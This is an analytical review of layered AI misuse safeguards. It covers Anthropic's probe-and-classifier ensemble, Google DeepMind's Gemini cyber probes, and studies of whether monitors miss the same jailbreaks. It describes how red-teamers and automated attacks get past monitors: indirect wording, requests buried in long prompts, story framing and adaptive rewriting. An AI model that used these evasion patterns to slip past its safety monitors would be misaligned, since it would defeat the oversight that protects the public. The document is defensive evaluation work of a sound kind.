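The researchers trained the probe on soft labels from a larger classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They used about a quarter of the available exchanges because adding more did not help. The probe's remaining errors therefore probably come from its simple design or from gaps shared across the data, rather than from too few examples.

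### Testing the probe and classifier together

The ensemble experiment used about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An attack counted as successful if the graders judged the complete response harmful and the system had not flagged it at any point. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate the success rate. For instance, a response could reveal something harmful before the system flags it.

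The researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers, which run as separate models. The small one was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one on an internal model about a third of that size. The probe alone did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. They combined pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their logits. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

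The researchers attribute the difference to error correlation. On the red-team exchanges, the small classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the extra-small classifier's. (Rank correlation measures how similarly two detectors order the same cases.) This agrees with the theory of averaging. The probe learned from the same kind of data as the external classifiers, so the lower correlation probably comes from its different input, the guarded model's activations.

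However, the probe is more accurate than the extra-small classifier as well as less correlated with the small one, and a more accurate detector would usually help more even if the correlations were equal. A better control would pair the small classifier with a second external classifier as accurate as the probe. The correlation was also measured only on attack attempts, while the threshold depends on which harmless conversations score highest. If both detectors tended to give high scores to the same legitimate biology questions, this measurement would not show it.

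Although all the systems refused WildChat requests at the same rate, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. General conversations contain few such requests, so a threshold that suits WildChat can still be too strict for biologists.

The researchers also chose the mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. This flaw is minor because they tuned only one number per pair, every pair had the same advantage, and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, as expected for two detectors with similar accuracy.

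A more important gap is that Cunningham and colleagues compare the ensemble only with the two smaller classifiers, not with a single stronger monitor. Anthropic had a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku 4.5, and used it to label the probe's training data. The experiment is good evidence that a probe is a better second member than another small classifier, but it does not show whether the ensemble would outperform a classifier several times as large.

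### The production system

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates its response. The 5.5% or so that it escalates go to the external classifier, which is again based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

With a refusal threshold of 0, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −1 give a final score of 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the system refuses, although the classifier alone would not have. If the classifier's logit were −4, the final score would be −0.7 and the response would continue. The classifier can therefore prevent a refusal when the probe's logit is high, but only if its own logit is strongly negative. The system refused roughly 1 in 110 escalated exchanges.

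As in any cascade, the second stage cannot correct the first stage's misses, so averaging can only improve decisions within the escalated 5.5%. In the experiment with 7,000 exchanges, a cascade of this kind could outperform the small classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, that means running the classifier on about 1% of exchanges. The production setting is more cautious and escalates 5.5%, which takes about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

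Most of the compute saved relative to the plain cascade came from replacing the screening classifier with the probe. If the rebuilt 2025 design uses 100 units of compute, the plain cascade used 27.8. Screening accounted for 77% of that, and removing it leaves 6.4. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier instead of 10% reduces this to 3.5, the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Because the probe's score is already available from screening, including it in the average takes no extra compute, so the ensemble would be worthwhile even if it improved detection only slightly.

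### Comparing the four systems

The researchers reported the cost, refusal rate and red-team results for all four designs. The last column of the table adds 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
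| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Plain cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The production system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 1 is 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198 thousand attempts gives 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, a range that includes the whole interval for the plain cascade.

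It is better to compare the counts directly, because overlapping intervals do not prove that two systems are equally robust. At the plain cascade's rate, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in the 198,000 attempts made against the production system. If both systems had the same true rate and red-teamers found six vulnerabilities in total, the production system would have at most one of them about 51% of the time. The red-team results are therefore almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, and they are compatible with its being somewhat easier to break. If the true rates equaled the measured rates, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 8 million attempts against each system, about 40 times as many as the production system received.

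The evidence for examining prompts and responses together is stronger. All three later systems did this, and red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against them, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the 2025 design. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the later systems would occur about 4.5% of the time.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because attempts are not independent. One skilled person may submit thousands of variations and find several related weaknesses. Anthropic also changed the test conditions before testing the plain cascade. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and stopped deducting attempts from a limited credit. Better information should make successful attacks more common, while free access may attract casual attempts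 that lower the rate per thousand. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model.

The refusal rates also complicate the comparison. The production system refused about 40% more traffic than the plain cascade, so a stricter threshold could explain part of any gain in robustness. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction in the refusal rate relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the reduction is only about 32% relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073%. The reduction in compute is much larger than any of these uncertainties.

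No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as about one discovery per 580 hours. The plain cascade's bounty also produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

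### Reports from later in 2026

Anthropic first deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025 and planned to supplement them with more powerful classifiers that would search past traffic for jailbreaks. These could spend longer on each case because they did not have to keep pace with a response as it was generated. By February 2026, Anthropic relied less on this second check because it had not found the results actionable enough, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Detection for biological weapons therefore depended more on the real-time system.

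According to the same report, since May 2025 Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers. It had learned of private ones through its bounty and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. Most of them seemed to make the model's answers worse. But attackers have good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, and the company admits that its searches of private forums may have missed the places where jailbreaks circulate. The record also covers several models and repeated changes to the classifiers, so it does not test the January design in particular.

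Anthropic lets vetted users work without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life-sciences company. These exemptions reduce the harm from false alarms, which fall mostly on scientists, but the company lists stolen credentials from an exempt user as a possible route to dangerous help. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's blog commentary on the August 2026 edition of the company's risk report, Anthropic also disclosed that the biology classifiers had mistakenly not run on a large body of contractor traffic. The same commentary notes that the UK AI Security Institute appeared to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A low discovery rate in a bounty may therefore partly reflect who takes part.

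Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those on its other models. It combines them with access controls, the model's training, and offline monitoring, which it had played down for biology.

The strongest evidence that human bounties understate the danger came in October 2026, in an update to Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had taken part in bounties between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers for biology. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

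The update does not report how detailed the resulting answers were, so it does not establish how often the classifiers fail. But an attacker with similar tools could search much faster than the participants whose attacks produced the vulnerability rates in the table. Anthropic could also use these tools to test the ensemble better. It could run them for equal times against the probe alone, the external classifier alone and the two combined, with each set to the same refusal rate on production traffic, to measure how much the combination helps against attackers who adapt to it.

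## Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Google DeepMind has also paired a probe with a language model, in its case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares 13 probes and three language models as detectors, then combines probes with language models in a cascade. The work informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini, but the published results come from test sets, not the deployed system.

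### The task and the error measure

The detectors examine users' prompts to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attack requests are hard to pick out because many legitimate requests resemble them. A student may ask how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software, and a programmer may want code checked for vulnerabilities. The test data include such harmless requests as well as ordinary traffic. The attacks come in five sets: short requests, requests inside very long prompts, requests that emerge over several turns of a conversation, requests that use published jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro has worked into stories.

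To compare detectors on a single number, the researchers weighted the three kinds of error:

weighted error = (50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate + 2 × false-alarm rate on look-alikes) / 57

The reported totals match this formula if the rates are first averaged across the test sets of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also prompted to act as a detector, had average rates of 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.5% + 5 × 11.5% + 2 × 16.9%) / 57, or 2.04%.

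False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because true attacks are very rare. One extra percentage point of these false alarms counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. If 10 million prompts include 100 attacks, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. That may be reasonable for automatic checks but not for human review, since even Flash's false-alarm rate of 0.3% on short ordinary prompts would mean 30,000 flags in 10 million prompts.

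### Picking one probe out of a hundred

The researchers trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data, a separate set of prompts used to choose between probes. Across ten designs, the chosen probe's test error was on average 0.008 (0.8 percentage points) lower than the median seed's. Two unstable designs raised this average, accounting for about 70% of the total reduction, and the median reduction was only 0.003. For the probe the researchers used in later experiments, the reduction was 0.001.

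The design mattered much more. The median seed of the simplest design had a test error of 0.064. The researchers report an error of 0.025 for the best design, but 0.027 in their appendix.

Keeping the best of 100 seeds produces a single probe, not an ensemble, because the other 99 don't affect the final score. The quality of the choice also depends on the validation data. Here the validation prompts were all short, but many test prompts were longer. The selected design's chosen seed had a test error of 0.026, although another of its seeds reached 0.022. For one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed.

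Averaging all 100 scores would cancel part of the error that comes from the random start, and the developer would not need to know which seed is best. Compute would not be an obstacle, because the researchers estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so a hundred probes would cost less than a hundredth as much. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does not report a test of averaging in its main text or appendices.

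The gain from averaging would probably have varied by design. For the most unstable design, the median seed had a test error of 0.076 and the best seed had 0.022, so the probes must have disagreed often and averaging could have helped a lot. For the simplest design, the median was 0.064 and the best was 0.061. Because that design is so simple, its training problem has essentially one best solution. Training gets close to it from every seed, and averaging nearly identical probes changes very little.

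Different training data may produce more variety than different seeds. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes ten toxicity probes, each trained on a different subset of 500 examples. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.25. The paper cites this as evidence that combining the probes makes detection more robust. However, probes with different weights can produce nearly the same scores, because much of the information in a model's activations is redundant. The low similarity also does not show that the ten probes together would beat a single probe trained on all of their examples.

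### Attacks inside long prompts

The mean linear probe, the simplest design in the Gemini study, makes an error that pooling cannot fix. It scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts. The researchers made the long prompts by placing an attack request before, after or among the contents of software repositories. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

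Suppose that each of the 200 tokens in an attack request scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. The request alone averages 5. If it is part of a 900,000-token prompt, the prompt's average is (200 × 5 − 899,800) / 900,000, or about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack.

An ensemble of 100 mean linear probes would fail in the same way. Because the probes are linear, the average of their scores equals the score of one mean linear probe with their average weights. That probe would still dilute the attack, so the failure comes from bias rather than variance.

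An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others in the average, but this is not enough in very long prompts. If each attack token in the example had 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack would still have only about 2% of the total weight. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and flagged no long ordinary prompts, although the researchers write that this design flags too much on long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

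The researchers therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One solution is to replace the average with a maximum. In the example, the highest token score is 5 however long the prompt is. But false alarms add up over tokens, as they do in a streaming detector. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of at least one.

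As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average within each sliding window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Like the smoothing in Anthropic's probe, this usually reduces the effect of isolated high scores.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
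| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum over tokens, larger version | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

The designs that use a single-token maximum had high false-alarm rates partly because of their thresholds. The researchers set all thresholds on short prompts, where there are far fewer tokens that could trigger a false alarm. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caused more misses.

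Even with windows, the selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, perhaps because the evidence for them is spread across many windows.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design also uses the highest values across the tokens, together with the lowest. Its weighted error was 2.53%, no clear improvement on the selected probe.

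### How the probes compare with language models

The researchers write that one of their probes "outperforms all LLMs", but their main results table contradicts this.

| Detector | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | False alarms on short look-alikes | Published jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
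| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| The probe in the claim | 0.5% | 12.8% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |

The claim is about a variant of the selected probe, and this variant takes a maximum over single tokens after training. It beat only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models. Elsewhere the researchers describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the table better than the claim does.

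The ranking depends on the weights. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. With the original weights, the two best probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Flash does badly under those weights because it flags many look-alikes and gives only a yes-or-no answer, with no threshold to adjust.

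Small differences in the weighted error may also be due to chance. The long ordinary prompts have 25/57 of the weight, but there are only 812 of them, so a single false alarm adds about 0.05 percentage points to the error. The selected probe had ten false alarms on these prompts and Flash had six, which accounts for over a third of the gap between their weighted errors.

The differences between kinds of attack are larger. The selected probe missed far fewer of the published jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed twice as many of the attacks written as stories. A probe and a language model with such different weaknesses may do better together than either alone.

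### Deferring the uncertain cases

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, a language model classifies the prompt, and its classification replaces the probe's. Anthropic's system instead takes a weighted average of the two scores.

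The researchers' algorithm for finding good thresholds starts with the language model classifying every prompt. It then hands prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range, starting where this adds the least error per language model call saved. For example, if 1,000 prompts are sorted by probe score, the probe might be right about the lowest 600, while the language model would wrongly flag two of them. Giving these prompts to the probe would save 600 calls and remove two errors. On the next 200, the probe might make three more errors than the language model. A developer who wants the lowest error would leave those to the language model, while one who wants to save compute might give them to the probe. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than its language model, but only if the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong and gives those prompts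 extreme scores.

In the main setting, the cascade defers to Flash about 8% of the time, although the appendix gives 3% for the same setting. This cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Pairing the probe with Pro or Flash-Lite also improved on those models. Cascades with Flash had lower errors than those with Pro, the more expensive model, at every level of cost.

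The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak. Most of the 95% error bars on the graph of results overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the apparent order of the methods. The bars also measure different things, since a probe's bar reflects how much its result would change with another 100 seeds, while a language model's bar reflects the limited number of test prompts.

For the cascade's error bar, the researchers assume that its error is the average of the two detectors' errors, weighted by the share of prompts each decides. This treats the deferred prompts as a random sample. On that assumption, deferring 8% of prompts to Flash would reduce the selected probe's error only from 2.64% to 2.59%, and no cascade could have a lower error than both of its detectors. The bars are therefore only a rough guide to the uncertainty. The researchers also drew the curves by trying many thresholds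 on the test data, which makes the lowest point on each curve look slightly better than it should.

The saving in compute is much better established, because it does not depend on small differences in error. It may be larger in practice. The test data contain many more attacks and look-alikes than real traffic does, so a smaller share of real prompts would probably fall between the thresholds.

The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector.

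### A similar cascade for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had already tested a cascade of this kind on a broader category: conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. They trained their probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, using synthetic conversations. The cascade sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language-model monitor, then averaged the probe's and monitor's scores.

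For most of the monitors McKenzie and colleagues plotted, combining the monitor with the probe gave a higher AUC than using either alone. Even a fine-tuned version of the small model Gemma 3 1B, which was less accurate than the probe, improved the result. A monitor that repeated the probe's errors and added its own could not have done this, so they conclude that the probe and the monitor make different types of errors. In one case, the probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the writer had used an emergency exit. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe rated it low-stakes.

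Two exceptions fit the theory of averaging. Combining the probe with a prompted Gemma 3 1B, rather than a fine-tuned one, made performance much worse, as can happen when a weak member has equal weight. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, which may have been too accurate for the probe to improve on. The probe also used this model's activations, so the two may have made some of the same errors.

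Averaging the probe's and monitor's scores worked more consistently than taking the higher score or replacing the probe's score with the monitor's. The Gemini cascade uses replacement, so averaging might improve it, but the language model would have to give a graded score instead of a yes or no. McKenzie and colleagues obtained a graded score by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "high-stakes" and "low-stakes".

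These gains in AUC do not show that the cascade would help with rare hazards. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is still far too high for human review, the best probe had a recall of 43% and the best language model 55%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the tests could not detect its labelling errors, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

The rule of deferring the cases closest to the median score would also fail on real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the classes. If only 100 of 10 million outputs are hazardous, the median output is harmless. Deferring the middle 10% would send the language model a million outputs but almost none of the hazards, because a useful probe scores hazards well above the median. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this routing for deployment.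 The Gemini cascade avoids the problem because it defers prompts within a fixed range of scores, however many fall there.

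## Whether different safeguards miss different inputs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each paired a probe with a language model, and each pair seemed to do better than either member alone because the two made different mistakes. Developers often add more safeguards on the assumption that these will also make different mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption on seven safeguards. They could not show that any two safeguards failed together more often than two repeated attacks on an unprotected model both succeeded.

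### The joint miss rate

Suppose that two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of hazardous inputs, and that r is the correlation between their misses, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. If either safeguard can block an input, a hazard gets through only when both miss it:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two safeguards misses 10% of the inputs it should catch and the misses are independent, 1% of those inputs get past both. If the misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second safeguard then catches 45% of the inputs the first one misses, instead of 90%.

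When two safeguards have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses, r, cannot reach 1. If one misses 3% of inputs and the other misses 72%, both can miss the same input at most 3% of the time, which limits r to about 0.11. A low correlation may therefore mean only that one safeguard is much stronger than the other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about a stack, which is a series of safeguards that each have the power to block:

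- Can an attacker get the same harmful behaviours past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- What gets through when an attacker targets the whole stack?

The formula applies only to misses on the same prompt. An attacker might get a behaviour past each of two safeguards using different prompts, without finding one prompt that passes both. For example, a prompt has to be fluent to pass a filter for unnatural text, but fluency does not hide its meaning from a guard model.

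### Seven safeguards under two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful behaviours and two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, which refuses more often. Their seven safeguards were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes on the target model (one on an early layer and one on a middle layer), a filter for improbable text, a statistic for detecting unusual tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a perturbation aggregator. The aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns a response from the majority, whether that majority refuses or complies.

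The researchers attacked each safeguard in two ways. In one, an automated search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour. In the other, a language model rewrote its own prompts in response to the target's replies, with a median of 24 candidates. Both attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced. They ran each attack three times, so each attack rate in the table is based on 300 attempts. The last column comes from 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

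| Safeguard on Vicuna | Search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

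Only the guard model greatly reduced the success of the search attack. But it let through 19% of the rewriting attacks, hardly fewer than the 22% that succeeded with no safeguard. The rewriting attack tried far fewer prompts than the search, so more attempts cannot explain its greater success against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the search produces prompts the guard detects as jailbreaks, whereas rewriting makes the request itself look harmless.

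By contrast, the refusal-encouraging prompt did nothing against the search but cut the success of rewriting by two thirds. A developer who tested only with the search would have discarded it. This is a good argument for combining safeguards, although this prompt also made the model refuse more harmless requests than any other safeguard did.

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none of the prompts that the search produced, so a test with plain requests can be a poor predictor of how a detector handles such prompts. The researchers had set the probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark.

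### Why the misses coincide

For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation between the behaviours that got past each safeguard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations do not by themselves show a shared weakness, because the results of repeated runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The results of the rewriting attack led to the same conclusion.

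Differences in how easy behaviours are to elicit can produce such correlations. Suppose half of the behaviours are easy to elicit and half are hard, and each of two safeguards misses 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Even if the two safeguards' misses are independent within each half, their correlation across all the behaviours is 0.64.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each behaviour succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation for these pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The reduction was smaller on Llama 2 (34%) and with the rewriting attack (48%).

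A developer should still account for correlated misses when they occur because some inputs are harder for all the safeguards, since the safeguards still fail together. But the remedy depends on the cause. If misses coincide because the model readily performs certain behaviours, training it to refuse them may help more than adding another kind of detector.

The researchers also ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 only because neither blocked anything and both passed on Vicuna's own responses. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

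### Attacking the assembled stack

Because the guard model was much stronger than the other safeguards, the researchers also tested a stack of the remaining six. When the six were tested separately, 47% of attempts succeeded against all of them. When the search targeted the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded. The stack still did better than its strongest safeguard alone, which let through 65%. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member.

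Randomness in the search probably explains much of the difference between the estimated and measured rates, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions among the safeguards. If a search succeeds 74% of the time against the unprotected model, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, it succeeds in both of two runs on only 67% of behaviours (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to stop an extra 7% of attacks. The estimates for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 percentage points too low.

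Interactions between safeguards clearly affected harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The combined stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had answered with each safeguard alone. The refusal-encouraging prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model generates its response, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

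The guard model alone let through 3% of the search's attacks and refused 26% of these harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards raised refusals to 83% and lowered attack success to 2%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 100 harmless prompts, half of which the model refused even without the safeguards. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such borderline requests, so these rates overstate how often most users would have harmless requests refused.

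### How reliable the grader was

These attack rates depend on a language model's labels of each response as harmful or harmless. When the model graded the same response again, its label changed in 4.7% of 6,474 comparisons, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. These changes make safeguards look more diverse than they are, because identical responses can receive different labels. To prevent this, the researchers took the majority of five judgments and gave identical responses the same label.

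The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second model judged 167 of these harmful, so counting the refusals as safe would have understated the search's success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. On samples that both models graded, they agreed about 78% to 87% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.59.

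One author labelled 618 responses, mostly ones that the grader had graded inconsistently or refused to grade. Against these labels, the grader had 85% precision and 69% recall. When the human labels replaced the grader's, still no pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably higher than that between runs on the unprotected model. Grading errors of this size cannot explain a fall in attack success from 74% to 3%, but they could hide real differences among the weaker safeguards.

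### The model's own refusals as a detector

The probe blocked prompts that Llama 2 would have refused anyway, which leaves open how much detectors in general add to refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared the two by counting each refusal as a flag. It tested 15 open models on 2,248 requests, which were either harmful but worded in a way that looked harmless, or harmless but worded in a way that looked harmful. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

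They then set each detector's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model's refusals did. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. The published version, which uses the activations at the end of the user's request, caught 23% of the harmful requests. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 24%, and Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, caught 39.5%.

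Latent Guard did much better, at 44%, with activations from just before the model began its reply, but its score there closely followed the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this using requests that one model refused and another answered. Each model's scores tended to be higher for the requests it refused itself, whereas a score that depended only on the request would rank them the same way in both models. The scores of all the activation-based detectors that clearly beat refusals depended on the model's refusal decision in this way.

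Some of the apparent gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a sample of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. The true recall of refusals is therefore probably higher than 32%.

A detector with lower recall than the model's refusals can still be useful if it catches different requests. If Latent Guard's 23% recall were independent of the refusals, the two together would catch 48%, though with about twice as many false alarms. If it flagged only requests that the model refused, it would add nothing, except perhaps by helping to identify users who repeatedly try to misuse the model. A developer therefore needs to know the detector's recall on the requests that the model answers.

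### What monitors catch among answered requests

Karne (2026) measured this directly in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He had a language model write blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. The model under test, Gemma 4 31B, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two automated graders agreed that it gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of these, so in most of these cases the softer wording still elicited what the blunt version was meant to get.

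Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows their recall on the indirect versions. The last column shows the share of all requests that only the monitor would stop, calculated by multiplying its recall on answered requests by the 53% of requests that the model answered.

| Monitor | All requests flagged | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Added to refusals |
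|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 14% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 29% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 11% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 12% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 13% |

The ratio between the two middle columns ranges from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. Ranking monitors by overall recall can also give the wrong order. For example, the attention probe flagged more requests than Qwen3Guard, but fewer of the ones the model answered.

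Karne argues that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. He tested this by shifting Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect requests by the average difference between blunt and indirect versions. With the text unchanged, Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%. This is good evidence of a bias that averaging several such guards would not remove.

Combining monitors helped little. At a total false-alarm rate of 1%, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in a softer form. When a flag from any one monitor was enough, the best pair missed 163 and all seven together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' rankings beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133. That result may be partly luck, because it was the best of many pairs and gpt-oss-safeguard's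 verdicts varied from run to run.

Karne's counts suggest that the monitors' misses are only weakly dependent, although he concludes that they miss the same requests. Both monitors in the best pair missed 163 requests, compared with the 149 expected if their misses had been independent. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.2. The stricter thresholds the pair needed to stay within the 1% limit were a larger problem than this correlation. The correlation would probably be higher across all harmful requests, since these 344 exclude many of the easiest ones.

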